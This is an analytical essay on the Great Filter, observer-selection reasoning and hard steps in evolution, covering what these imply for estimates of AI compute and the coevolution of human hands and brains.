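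*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a post about the Great Filter, lists the steps from dolphin to human intelligence and from human intelligence to technology as separate places where the filter might lie. It argues that most of the filter is probably in one place, because otherwise the factors would have to be very well balanced. This is roughly right for the first row of the table, where one factor is at least ten times the other in five cases out of six. But the smaller factor still averages about 30, so finding a large obstacle in one place doesn't show that the others were negligible.

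A commenter on the post objects that filters may interact. For example, a species might need to eat meat to evolve an understanding of other minds, but need to eat plants to take up farming. Two conditions that are each common could then be very rare together, so multiplying their separate frequencies would underestimate how strong the filter is.

### Why Earth has only one technological species

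The other reason to suspect a late hard step comes from evolution on Earth. Hanson reports that biologists such as George Gaylord Simpson and Ernst Mayr thought substantial tool use might be a very unlikely accident, since it has evolved only once. A difficult origin of life could explain the empty sky, but it can't explain this rarity, because animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before substantial tool use evolved.

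However, technology may have evolved only once because the first technological species prevents a second. Suppose that once suitable animals exist, a technological species appears on average every ten million years, and that the first one needs 100,000 years to secure its position. The chance that a second appears in that time is about 1%. So about 99% of technological species would be alone on their planet even if technology evolves this easily, compared with practically all of them if it is extremely hard. The absence of a second technological species on Earth is therefore almost no evidence about how hard it is for technology to evolve.

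Pre-emption can't explain why nobody came before us. If technological species appeared every ten million years on average, the chance of waiting 300 million years for the first would be about one in ten trillion. A long wait suggests that there was a hard step or that conditions became suitable only recently. Carter used the same evidence from timing.

A species without hands can't pre-empt others, so if only hands are rare, we might expect to share the Earth with other human-level minds. If one such species appears every five million years and lasts for five million, on average one exists at any given time, and the chance of finding none is 37%. If one appears only every 50 million years and lasts as long, the chance of finding none is 90%. Extinct ones would have left bones but no tools. The lack of living neighbors, if dolphins don't qualify, is therefore some evidence against the idea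 that Earth produces handless minds very often. It is hardly any evidence against their being common across planets, since one every 50 million years would still be enough for most old planets with complex animals to have produced one.

### The same case under the Self-Indication Assumption

These results change under SIA, because we then multiply the probability of each possibility by the number of observers like us that it would produce.

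Suppose that only one planet in a million gets past a hard step. In the two-step example, the possibility that neither step was hard keeps its full weight of 0.4. The weights of the two possibilities with one hard step shrink by a factor of a million, and the weight of "both" shrinks by a factor of a trillion. The probability that the cognitive step was hard therefore falls from 0.5 to about one in a million, before we have looked at any other evidence. It stays at about one in a million when we learn that the bodily step was hard.

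If we also know that at least one step was hard, the two possibilities with a single hard step have become less likely by the same factor, so their ratio is still four to one. The probability that the cognitive step was hard is then 0.8. Learning that the bodily step was hard lowers it to one in a million, because a hard cognitive step would require a second million-to-one stroke of luck. SIA thus has the same effect as the limit from the dates, and it also applies to fixed conditions.

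But under SIA, the empty sky is a poor reason to think that any past step was hard. Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA favors a filter that lies ahead of us, because there are many more observers in our position if many species reach our stage and then fail to spread than if few species get this far. Suppose we initially assign a probability of only 0.001 to a future obstacle that stops nearly every civilization. After weighting by observers, the probability that the cognitive step was hard is about 0.001 instead of 0.8. This supports the evolutionary argument, but it also implies a gloomy outlook for humanity.

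Shulman and Bostrom note that if advanced civilizations could run large numbers of conscious simulations of people like us, SIA would make us very confident that we are in one. The empty sky we observe might then not match the real universe. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses this possibility against Grace's conclusion. SIA would still count against the idea that intelligence is hard to evolve, because it favors universes in which civilizations are common enough to run the simulations.

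Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument. According to that argument, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because a long future would make us unusually early humans. Those who find SIA's conclusions too strong still need a way to decide whom to count under SSA.

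### Whether minds without technology count

When the question is how hard intelligence is to evolve, it makes little difference whether the reference class is "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings", both of which Shulman and Bostrom suggest. The choice matters more when the question is about technology, because a mind without technology can still be an observer.

In both of the earlier pictures, one life-bearing planet in a million produces a technological civilization. In "rare minds", human-level minds evolve on only one such planet in a million, and they always build industry. In "rare technology", one planet in ten evolves such minds, but only one in 100,000 of those planets develops industry.

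If the reference class contains every species with human-level minds, each counted once, then all members are technological in the first picture and only one in 100,000 is in the second. The fact that we are technological therefore favors the first picture, where minds are rare, by 100,000 to 1. If the class contains only civilizations, all members are technological in both pictures, so the fact favors neither. Shulman used a class of this kind in his talk, where he reasoned as if the Earth were a random draw from planets with civilizations.

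The wider class weakens the evolutionary argument. In the example with two steps, suppose that only one intelligent species in a million gets past a hard bodily step. Our being technological then makes it very unlikely that the bodily step was hard, so if we know that at least one of the steps was hard, it was almost certainly the cognitive one. Direct evidence of bodily luck could still bring the probability of a hard cognitive step back to 0.5, but without such evidence we could no longer treat bodily luck as a serious alternative.

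How far this holds depends on population sizes, because SSA usually applies to individual observers and technology can support very many of them. If a technological species has a thousand times as many members over its history as one without technology, the odds in favor of rare minds fall from 100,000:1 to about 100:1. If it has a million times as many, about 91% of all minds are technological even in the second picture, and the evidence for rare minds almost disappears. Nobody knows the true ratio, which depends partly on how many humans are still to come.

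It is also hard to know where a wide class should stop. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, points out that animals greatly outnumber humans, so if each counted equally, it would be very odd to find oneself human. He therefore weights observers by the size of their minds. But this would make humans atypical again if enormous artificial minds dominated the future, and he concludes that such minds are less likely to be built. It seems wrong that we could learn so much about engineering from a rule for counting observers.

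The narrow class also has a problem, as a variation on God's Coin Toss shows. On heads, God creates ten people and puts a toolbox in every room. On tails, he creates a thousand people and puts a toolbox in only one room. You wake up in the dark, turn on the light and see a toolbox. That is surely good evidence for heads, and using the wide class correctly gives odds of 1,000 to 1. Someone who used the narrow class, counting only people with toolboxes, would disregard that evidence and stay at even odds.

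A defender of the narrow class could reply that nobody has ever been unsure whether they had hands. They could also say that only a technological species can investigate how it evolved, since a handless one would have no telescopes and no way to date rocks. The second reply is not very convincing, because a clever dolphin could notice that it had no technology without being able to date rocks. The first is better, but it applies equally to echolocation, where Shulman and Bostrom treat what we find on Earth as evidence. Neither class gives sensible answers in every case.

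Under SIA, we don't have to choose whether to count the handless minds. Both pictures contain the same number of civilizations and so, if the civilizations are of similar size, the same number of people in our position. Considering our own existence therefore doesn't change the odds between rare minds and rare technology.

### The cost of repeating evolution

The difference between cognitive and bodily luck also affects estimates of how much computing power it would take to evolve intelligence artificially. Shulman and Bostrom's range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> floating-point operations per second, sustained for a year, comes to between about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated about 10<sup>41</sup> operations by multiplying 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second by 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of evolution. Her estimate was one of six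 "biological anchors" for the computation needed to develop transformative AI with the methods of the time. It covers the computation done by all animals from the first animals with neurons to modern humans (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), and Cotra meant it as an upper bound.

Both estimates assume that one run of evolution is enough. If only one planet in a million evolves human-level brains, engineers should expect to need about a million runs, and Cotra's estimate rises from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup>. The increase might be smaller, because engineers could save the simulated world just before the rare event and rerun only what follows.

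Bodily luck does not multiply the computation needed in this way. If one planet in ten evolves human-level minds and almost none of those minds ever smelt iron, the engineers still need only about ten runs, since they can stop as soon as the minds appear. Even if good hands are necessary for a brain like ours to evolve, the engineers can give hands to every simulated creature from the start instead of waiting for them to evolve.

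Simulating the evolution of intelligence would require simulating hands and objects to hold, which Shulman and Bostrom's range of computing estimates leaves out because it counts only neurons. This could take a lot of computation if the simulation had to be physically detailed. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it would, and expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. The extra computation depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be, not on how many planets fail to evolve hands.

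A factor of a million is also modest compared with the other uncertainties. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding evolution's inefficiencies, such as its repeated production of lethal mutations. That range is much wider than the six orders of magnitude that cognitive luck might add, but luck of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> would make the project hopeless however much engineers saved.

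Luck in the evolution of cognition would matter even to engineers who don't plan to rerun evolution. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain with an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity and appeared by sheer luck somewhere between chimpanzees and humans. Before that, a crude substitute did the hard module's job, and the easy module evolved alongside it. If this is what happened, the smooth progress from worms to apes would give engineers little idea of what remained to be found. If the lucky step was instead the evolution of the hand, selection could have improved the whole brain gradually, and engineers would have no such module to find.

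## How to test whether a proposed hard step belongs to this class

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed criteria for recognizing hard steps in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. As Mills and colleagues summarize them, a hard step must have happened only once in the history of life, it must depend on several genes, and an intelligent species must be impossible without it. A step could meet all three criteria and still be irrelevant to AI, because none of them separates a better brain from a better skeleton. Five questions come closer to what we need:

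1. Was the step necessary for technology, or would another route have served?
2. Was it rare, or only unrepeated?
3. Did it depend on a random wait, a delay or a fixed condition?
4. Did it make minds better, or only let minds do more?
5. Does an engineer with computers already have what the step provided, or need to rebuild it?

The first three help decide whether the step could explain why technological civilizations are rare, and the other two help decide whether that matters for AI.

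### Necessity

To show that technology needed a step, we have to explain why nothing else could have replaced it. The best explanations come from physics and chemistry. For example, Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that open fires need at least 88% of today's oxygen level. Such a limit comes from how combustion works, so it would apply to any species that used fire.

The fact that our own ancestors took the step is much weaker evidence. We know of only one path to technology, so even features that made no difference can look essential. Barrow and Tipler's list includes an internal skeleton, but octopuses are clever and use tools without bones. A technological species might need a skeleton to support a large body on land, but that is a separate claim. Barrow and Tipler asked what an intelligent species needs, so hands could fail their test even if technology requires them.

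Claims that evolution could never have found another way also deserve some suspicion. In *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij (2015) analyzed 32 states that major groups of organisms seem unable to reach. He argues that no constraint of this kind is absolute and that most reflect limited time and energy.

If technology can arise by more than one route, it is less rare than it would be by any single route. In *The Cosmic Zoo*, Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) include a "Many Paths" model among their ways of estimating how likely complex life is. If ten independent routes each work on one planet in a million, about one planet in 100,000 has at least one route that works.

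### Rare, or only unrepeated

Convergent evolution is the best evidence that a trait is not extremely hard to reach. Image-forming eyes, for example, may have evolved about 40 times. Repeats among close relatives are weaker evidence, because the relatives may have inherited genes for the difficult part from a common ancestor. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, a 2015 review, describes a finding that more distantly related lineages less often repeat an adaptation through the same genetic processes.

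A single origin is harder to interpret. Barrow and Tipler realized that a trait might look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. They therefore required a candidate trait to involve several genes, reasoning that a complicated trait would leave traces in the descendants of any lineage that lost it. This requirement doesn't help with lineages that died out completely, because they left no descendants to examine.

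Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique with 55 that evolved repeatedly, and found that the supposedly unique ones were significantly older. Either early evolution was less repeatable, or the evidence of repeats has been lost over time. To see how easily that evidence could be lost, he looked at innovations that evolved repeatedly and fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, which some marine snails use in predation. Mills and colleagues report that 50 to 75% of the groups with such an innovation and a fossil record contain five or fewer species. If such small groups had lived and died out early in the history of life, we would not know about them. The amoeba *Paulinella* and its two photosynthetic relatives are a similarly small and recent group, while the much older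 lineage that acquired photosynthesis separately includes more than 500,000 species of land plants alone.

Lost evidence is a less convincing explanation for recent steps. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, most of the 23 innovations are over half a billion years old, but human language is an exception. Vermeij thinks language is such a good idea that it would evolve again. Its usefulness is a reason to expect language to spread once it exists, but not a strong reason to think it evolves easily.

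A trait can also remain unique because the first lineage to have it prevents others from establishing it. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, studied why living things have evolved only two ways of using light for energy, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a pigment bound to a single small protein. In their model, chlorophyll yields more energy for the protein invested in dim light, and retinal yields more above roughly a tenth of full sunlight. Retinal is unusually common in the ocean above a similar light level. A third system would start out inefficient and face an efficient competitor at every light level, so it would probably fail even if it evolved often.

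UC Davis also describes a later study of molluscs by Vermeij and others, in which new traits appeared more often after some mass extinctions. We would expect this if incumbents normally hold newcomers back, although the changed environment could also explain it. Incumbents and lost evidence make a step's uniqueness poor evidence that it was hard, but they can't show that it was easy.

Whether a step looks unique also depends on how we describe it. At least four other lineages have evolved multicellular bodies about as complex as those of animals. Animals differ from them in having cells that lack walls and can swallow other cells. Adding detail to the description makes the step more likely to look unique, so it is better to describe only the function that technology needs.

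### Random waits, delays and fixed conditions

The dates when steps evolved limit random waits and delays but not fixed conditions. To distinguish a delay from a random wait, Mills and colleagues proposed checking when the Earth first provided the environment that the step required. If the step followed quickly, the lack of that environment probably delayed it.

A short gap can mislead, because we see only a history in which every necessary step succeeded. The Earth became habitable between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago, and the earliest chemical traces of life are about 3.7 billion years old, so life had between 200 and 800 million years to appear. If life was the first of five hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, then in Carter's model it would appear within 200 million years in 17% of successful histories and within 800 million years in 54%. Its early appearance is therefore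 only modest evidence that it was easy.

Long gaps can mislead too, because the step may have been impossible until some condition that nobody has identified was met. Besides oxygen, researchers have suggested nutrients, temperature, salinity, ozone and plate tectonics. With so many candidates, it is very likely that at least one changed shortly before any given step. Such a change is a good explanation for the gap only if we have independent evidence that the step needed it.

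Fixed conditions are the hardest of the three to assess from the Earth alone, because it gives us only one starting composition. To learn how unusual that composition is, we have to look at other planets.

### Better minds, or more powerful ones

Mills and colleagues distinguish agency, the capacity to change one's environment deliberately, from cognition, which includes knowing how to make the changes. A cognitive step improves cognition, while many non-cognitive preconditions only increase agency. To test a proposed step, we can imagine an animal gaining the feature while its brain stays the same. A dolphin with hands could build more, but it wouldn't immediately think any better. Language would be a cognitive step, because it would improve the dolphin's learning by giving it access to what other dolphins had worked out.

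The evidence comes from comparing the brains and behavior of animals that have the feature with those of animals that lack it. This comparison is difficult because what an animal achieves depends on both its agency and its cognition. An animal without hands, for example, might fail a puzzle that it understands.

One review cited by Mills and colleagues found no higher cognitive ability in humans without a precursor in other animals. This counts against the idea that technology required an entirely new mental faculty. But a large difference in degree could still have required a lucky change in the brain.

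### What an engineer already has

An engineer can skip some cognitive steps as well as bodily ones. If evolution had needed great luck to produce an animal that could remember a million facts exactly, that would not suggest that AI is hard to build, because hard disks can already store that many facts exactly. To answer the fifth question, we should compare what existing machines can do with the particular function that the step provided.

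It is easy to define that function too narrowly. A camera replaces the eye's lens and retina, but it doesn't recognize what is in the picture. A biological part may also do something nobody has noticed. Shulman and Bostrom say computer models of single neurons have predicted the neurons' behavior impressively well but could still have subtle flaws that matter.

They also cite a disagreement about how far back the relevant steps go. The AI researcher Shane Legg suggested that engineers could repeat evolution's progress with relatively few resources, partly because nervous systems are less than a billion years old. The computer scientist Eric Baum argued that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, because the organization of the genome helps evolution search. If he is right, an engineer who wants to evolve intelligent programs may have to rebuild something that looks like pure molecular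 biology.

### The published lists

Mills and colleagues compiled eight published lists of hard steps. Two are by Carter, and the others are by Barrow and Tipler, McKay, McCabe and Lucas, Lenton and Watson, Lingam and Loeb, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The first two columns below come from this compilation. The other two do not, and give provisional answers to the fourth and fifth questions.

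| Candidate | Lists (of 8) | Effect on minds | Must an engineer rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | None directly | No |
| Fermentation of glucose | 1 | Energy only | No |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | 5 | Energy and oxygen only | No |
| Aerobic respiration | 1 | Energy only | No |
| Rise of oxygen in the air | 2 | Allowed large, active animals | No |
| Cells with nuclei | 6 | Made neurons possible | Probably not |
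| Complex multicellular bodies | 4 | Made nervous systems possible | Probably not |
| Precursor of the eye | 1 | More information to process | Only the processing |
| Chordates (the group that includes vertebrates) | 1 | Unclear: includes a nerve cord | Perhaps in part |
| Endoskeleton | 1 | Support for the body | No |
| Ecosystems on land | 1 | Disputed | Disputed |
| Animal intelligence | 1 | Better minds | Yes |
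| *Homo sapiens* | 8 | Depends on the author's meaning | Depends on the author's meaning |

Most of these candidates are steps in chemistry or body structure, which an engineer can ignore even if they were extremely improbable. Only McKay's list has a separate entry for animal intelligence. According to SpaceRef, he wanted to find the shortest time in which intelligence could develop after life began.

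The last row matters most for AI but is the least informative. To keep the table simple, Mills and colleagues merged similar entries, so *Homo sapiens* covers Carter's "final breakthrough in cerebral development", McKay's "human intelligence" and the "civilization" in Carter's later list. A breakthrough in the brain is a cognitive step by definition, but civilization could have been improbable because of the climate or a shortage of suitable crops. All eight lists therefore include an improbable late step, but not all of them identify it as the evolution of a human-level mind.

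This habit is also common outside the eight lists. Mussini notes in *Children of time* (2023) that estimates of the number of technological civilizations elsewhere often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off, because only one species on Earth has built such a civilization.

### A clear case: oxygen in the air

The rise of oxygen is easy to classify. It was probably necessary for technology, since smelting metal without fire would be very difficult. But people can live on less oxygen than fires need, so a planet with 70% of today's level could support people but not open fires.

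We can't tell from Earth alone whether oxygen-rich air is rare, because Earth gives us only one history of oxygen to study. Oxygen may have needed only time to build up here. But on a planet with a different initial composition, rocks and volcanic gases might absorb oxygen forever as fast as life produced it. In that case, the rise of oxygen would depend on a fixed condition, the planet's initial composition, as well as on time.

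These uncertainties matter for estimating the number of civilizations, but not for estimating how difficult AI is to build. Oxygen lets an animal run a large brain, but it doesn't determine how the brain works, and computers don't need it. AI would be no harder to build if only one planet in a million had enough oxygen.

### A mixed case: long life

A mixed case is a step in the body or surroundings that may also have driven the evolution of better minds. A long natural life is a possible example. Technology probably needs it, since a metalworker needs years to learn the craft and more years to teach it, and most octopuses live for only a year or two. On this evidence alone, long life seems only to let minds do more.

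But it may also change which minds evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. If its descendants live longer, the benefits of learning better outweigh these drawbacks. Improvements then spread faster, so others that depend on them have more opportunities to evolve.

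The implications for AI depend on how readily brains evolve once intelligence is rewarded. Suppose one lineage in a thousand evolves long lives, and half of those evolve human-level minds. Or suppose half of all lineages evolve long lives, but only one in a thousand of those evolves such minds. Either way, one lineage in two thousand evolves human-level minds. In the first case, the reward for intelligence is rare, but engineers can provide it themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving evolving programs a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. In the second case, the reward is common, but evolving such a mind still takes a great deal of luck, which could be a serious problem for engineers.

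We can look at other lineages with the same bodily feature to find out which case is closer to the truth. Giant tortoises can live for more than a century without being very intelligent, so long life isn't enough to produce high intelligence. Elephants and parrots are long-lived and intelligent, but they may live long partly because they are intelligent. It would help to know whether the body changed before the brain grew, although that order wouldn't prove that one caused the other.

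The answer depends on the mixed cases because the clear non-cognitive steps are mostly ancient, while the doubt about AI is greatest for the last stretch before humans. The dates allow for about one hard step in that stretch, and two of the main candidates outside the brain, hands and cooking, may both have affected how the brain evolved. The evolutionary argument still holds if good hands were the hard step and better brains followed readily. But if good hands were easy to evolve and the brain still needed luck to make use of them, the hard step was cognitive.

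## Dexterous hands and the evolution of the brain

An animal gains more from a good idea if it can act on it, so dexterous hands may have influenced which brains natural selection favored. This makes hands harder than oxygen to classify as a non-cognitive precondition of technology.

### What is unusual about the human hand

People can press the pad of the thumb squarely against the pads of the fingers, a movement anatomists call opposition. This gives us a good precision grip, in which the thumb and fingertips hold a small object such as a needle or a stone flake. In a power grip, the fingers clamp something larger, such as a hammer handle, against the palm. Chimpanzees can hang from a branch by their hands for a long time, but their thumbs are short compared with their fingers, which makes their precision grip inefficient.

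Two smaller features help the hand bear heavy loads. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have a separate muscle for bending the tip of the thumb. We also have a small bony projection, the styloid process, at the base of the middle finger's palm bone. It keeps the joint there from bending backwards when someone strikes one stone with another.

Human hands are also free from locomotion, because humans walk upright. Animals that climb and swing through trees do best with a long, hook-shaped hand. Walking on all fours on the ground favors a shorter hand, in which the thumb can reach the fingers more easily.

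Some of these features are very old. According to the archaeologist Alastair Key's *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026), the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably already had a fairly long thumb and may even have had the separate thumb muscle. If so, chimpanzees lost a good thumb that our ancestors kept. The styloid process seems to be much younger, since the earliest known example is in a 1.42-million-year-old hand bone of *Homo erectus*. The human hand is therefore an old primate hand with modest changes that came at different times.

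### Tools came before large brains

The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues announced their discovery in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (2015). According to Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya*, the finds include pounding tools, cores from which the makers struck sharp flakes, and the stones on which they pounded the cores.

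Excavators found no fossils of the makers at the site. But the only known hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) of that date had brains no bigger than those of living African apes, as *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* notes. One candidate is *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the famous skeleton Lucy. However, *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) cites an analysis of the joint at the base of the little finger which suggests that this species most likely couldn't make stone tools.

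Toolmaking may be older still. Key uses the spacing of the known sites to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago. Later sites suggest that they rarely stopped for long, and *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* argues for an unbroken record in Africa from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The hominins at Namorotukunan in Kenya, where the tools are between 2.75 and 2.44 million years old, appear to have understood well how different rocks break, according to *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*.

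The thumb seems to have become more powerful well after the first tools. Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021), in *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, built computer models of the thumbs of 22 individuals, including chimpanzees, fossil hominins and modern humans. They calculated the turning force one muscle could exert to bring the thumb towards the palm and fingers. Muscles don't fossilize, so they modeled the early species twice, once with a muscle of human strength and once with one of chimpanzee strength. The force they calculated for *Australopithecus* was between those of chimpanzees and modern humans when they assumed human strength, and close to that of chimpanzees when they assumed chimpanzee strength.

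Two thumb bones from Swartkrans in South Africa did much better, so Karakostis and colleagues date the improvement to about 2 million years ago. Two bones are thin evidence for a date, and nobody knows whether they belonged to early *Homo* or to *Paranthropus*, a side branch of the hominins with huge chewing teeth and small brains. It is also possible that other muscles made up for a weak one.

*New fossils reveal the hand of Paranthropus boisei* (Mongle, Orr and colleagues, 2025) describes the first hand bones securely matched to a skull and teeth of the genus *Paranthropus*. The skeleton is about 1.5 million years old. Its thumb and fingers have humanlike proportions, and Mongle and colleagues conclude that *P. boisei* could make and use tools in some capacity. Other bones in the hand resemble a gorilla's and suggest a very strong grip, useful for climbing and for stripping tough plants.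 A summary by Nature Asia (2025) adds that the species may not have been able to pinch precisely. According to *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*, it is still unresolved whether *Paranthropus* made any of the stone tools found near its remains.

Brains grew after the first steps in toolmaking. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimeters, a third the size of ours. *Homo erectus* had nearly doubled that by about 1.5 million years ago. Key dates the first humanlike changes in the frontal lobes to after 1.7 million years ago.

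| Million years ago | Hands and tools | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Footprints of upright walkers at Laetoli, Tanzania | About the size of an ape's |
| 3.3 | Oldest known stone tools | About the size of an ape's |
| 2.0–1.8 | More powerful thumb in some hominins | Growing in *Homo* |
| 1.8–1.7 | First hand-axes | Frontal lobes begin to change soon after |
| 1.5 | Humanlike hand proportions in *Paranthropus boisei* | Still small in *Paranthropus*, much larger in *Homo erectus* |
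| 0.3 | Powerful thumb in *Homo naledi* | Small in *H. naledi*, close to modern size in some other species |

This order rules out the idea that a large brain had to come first and the hands were put to use afterwards, but it doesn't rule out an early change in the brain's organization, because a fossil skull preserves the brain's size and outline but not its wiring.

### The idea that hands and brains drove each other

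Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that hands could hardly have become good enough to make weapons or throw stones accurately while our ancestors still used them for walking and climbing. In his account, upright walking came first and freed the hands, which made tools possible. Friedrich Engels went further in an essay he wrote in 1876, arguing that work itself had improved the hand over many generations, and that work and then speech had driven the growth of the brain.

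The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn took up the idea in 1960, drawing on fossils of small-brained hominins and stone tools of similar age. He argued that the simplest tools had changed which traits natural selection favored, so that much of the modern human body, including the hand and the large brain, resulted from tool use rather than causing it.

Biologists now describe this as a feedback loop. Suppose hominins cut meat from carcasses with sharp flakes. Those with stronger grips or better control get more food and leave more descendants, who rely more on tools and invent better ones. Better tools then increase the rewards for skill and intelligence.

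Experiments with living people support parts of this loop. According to Key, people with stronger precision grips and longer digits use stone flakes more efficiently. The length of the thumb relative to the index finger makes no significant difference, so our long thumbs may not be an adaptation to stone tools. He also cites Hecht and colleagues, who found that differences in the brain's wiring correlated with how well people learned to make hand-axes. If such differences were heritable, selection for toolmaking could have changed the brain directly.

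Toolmaking may also have favored the evolution of language. In another experiment that Key cites, people passed on stone-toolmaking skills better when they could actively teach, particularly when they could talk. This is one way a change in the body could have led to a cognitive advance.

The loop makes cause and effect hard to separate. In Key's example, hominins may have been unable to handle large hand-axes until they had the styloid process, or generations of handling large hand-axes may have favored those who had it. The earliest hand-axes are about 300,000 years older than the earliest known styloid process, but hand bones of *H. erectus* are so rare that this gap isn't strong evidence for either view.

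### Tests across living primates

Humans have both dexterous hands and large brains, but this is only weak evidence that one led to the other. A species probably needs some version of both to build a technological civilization, so any species that built one would probably find that it had both, even if the traits were unrelated in every other animal. This is another observation selection effect. To avoid it, we have to look at species that didn't build a civilization.

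Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, spent 112 hours watching captive adults of 36 primate species handle food. They sorted 962 episodes into eight categories by whether the animal used one hand or two, moved its hands and fingers together or independently, and handled one object or two. The categories could be ranked by difficulty, because a species that managed a harder one could usually manage all the easier ones. Each species' score was the average of the highest levels it reached in each episode.

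Species with larger brains for their body weight scored higher. In the best-fitting model, which covered 34 species, a brain twice as large was associated with a score about 0.9 higher on the eight-level scale, for species with the same body weight and habitat. Living mainly on the ground instead of in the trees was associated with a similar increase. Brain size, body weight and time on the ground together accounted for 73% of the variation between species, and diet quality added nothing. Tool-using species also scored higher, but tool use alone accounted for only about an eighth of the variation.

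For comparison, Heldstab and colleagues watched people eating in the cafeteria of the University of Zurich. The human score was 5.4, slightly above the 5.0 they would have predicted for a primate with our brain size. They suggest that walking upright may account for the difference.

Baker and colleagues studied anatomy instead of behavior, comparing the lengths of the palm bones of the thumb and index finger in 95 living and extinct primates. Their statistical methods allowed for related species resembling each other. For a given length of the index finger's bone, a brain twice as large went with a thumb bone about 8 or 9% longer. Without the six hominins in the sample, the figure was 6 to 8%, so the relationship doesn't depend on our own lineage.

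Five of the six hominins had much longer thumbs than the proportions of other primates' hands would predict. When the model also took brain size into account, only *Australopithecus sediba* remained an exception. The test was fairly lenient, since a species counted as an exception only if its thumb length fell in a very unlikely part of the predicted range. Even so, the human thumb looks much less exceptional for a primate with a brain as large as ours.

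*A. sediba* also shows why thumb length is an imperfect measure of dexterity. Its thumb was very long but, in the models of Karakostis and colleagues, much less powerful than a modern human's. Baker and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a measure of how freely the thumb and index finger can move a small object between them, and found that brain size predicted this too.

### Which part of the brain changed

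Baker and colleagues could analyse the neocortex and cerebellum separately in 49 of the species. The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, handles perception, planning and voluntary movement, among other things. The cerebellum, at the back, helps coordinate movements. Long thumbs were associated with a large neocortex but not with a large cerebellum. For a given finger length and cerebellum size, doubling the size of the neocortex was associated with a thumb bone about 12 to 15% longer.

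Baker and colleagues had expected both parts to matter, because both help guide the hand. Heldstab and colleagues had found the same pattern in a small sample and thought it might mean that dexterity has more to do with cognition than with motor skill. But the neocortex contains the motor areas that control the fingers and the parietal areas that help guide them by sight, so the additional tissue could be mainly for operating the hand.

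This matters for AI because, if the extra brain tissue in dexterous species mostly operates the hand, the correlation between dexterity and brain size is no evidence that hands encouraged better reasoning. Baker and colleagues avoid treating brain size as a measure of general intelligence. Heldstab and colleagues offer some evidence of a link between dexterity and cognition. Performance on cognitive tests accounted for 55% of the variation in their dexterity scores across 15 genera, and performance on another set of tests accounted for 40% across 19 genera. This is hard to interpret if some of the tests required the animals to handle things, since good hands would then have helped directly.

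### What the correlation can't settle

A correlation across dozens of species is good evidence that hands and brains have tended to change together over many millions of years, but it doesn't show which changed first. Better hands could have made larger brains more useful, or the reverse. Both could also have evolved in response to something else, such as food that animals have to extract from shells or bark. Baker and colleagues used brain size to predict thumb length in their model, but their result doesn't depend on the brain having changed first.

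The aye-aye, a lemur with very long, thin fingers, may have made up for its hands with its brain. Its hands look badly suited to complex manipulation, but it handles food more skillfully than other lemurs do, using its thumbs to hold the food in place. Aye-ayes have very large brains for lemurs.

Carnivores are a different kind of exception. An earlier study found no relationship between brain size and how skillfully they used their forelimbs to eat. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that the structure of the paw may limit how dexterous it can evolve to be, while primates started with a hand adapted for grasping. If they are right, the loop between hands and brains can start only in lineages that already have a suitable limb.

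The early dates for upright walking and stone tools fit Darwin's and Washburn's accounts better than a brain-first account. But *Homo naledi* had a powerful thumb and a small brain only about 300,000 years ago, and *P. boisei* had humanlike hand proportions without a large brain. Dexterous hands did not reliably lead to large brains, at least not within the time these species existed.

### Tools without hands

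Many animals use tools without anything like a hand. New Caledonian crows hold sticks in their beaks. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes an experiment in which Betty, the crow who bent a wire into a hook, had to use a short stick to get a longer one, use that to get a still longer one, and use the last to reach food. She succeeded on her first attempt at the three-tool problem, without first trying to reach the food with a tool that was too short. *A novel tool-use mode in animals* describes another crow, who couldn't pick up a large wooden ball, so he pushed a thin stick into a hole in it and flew off with both.

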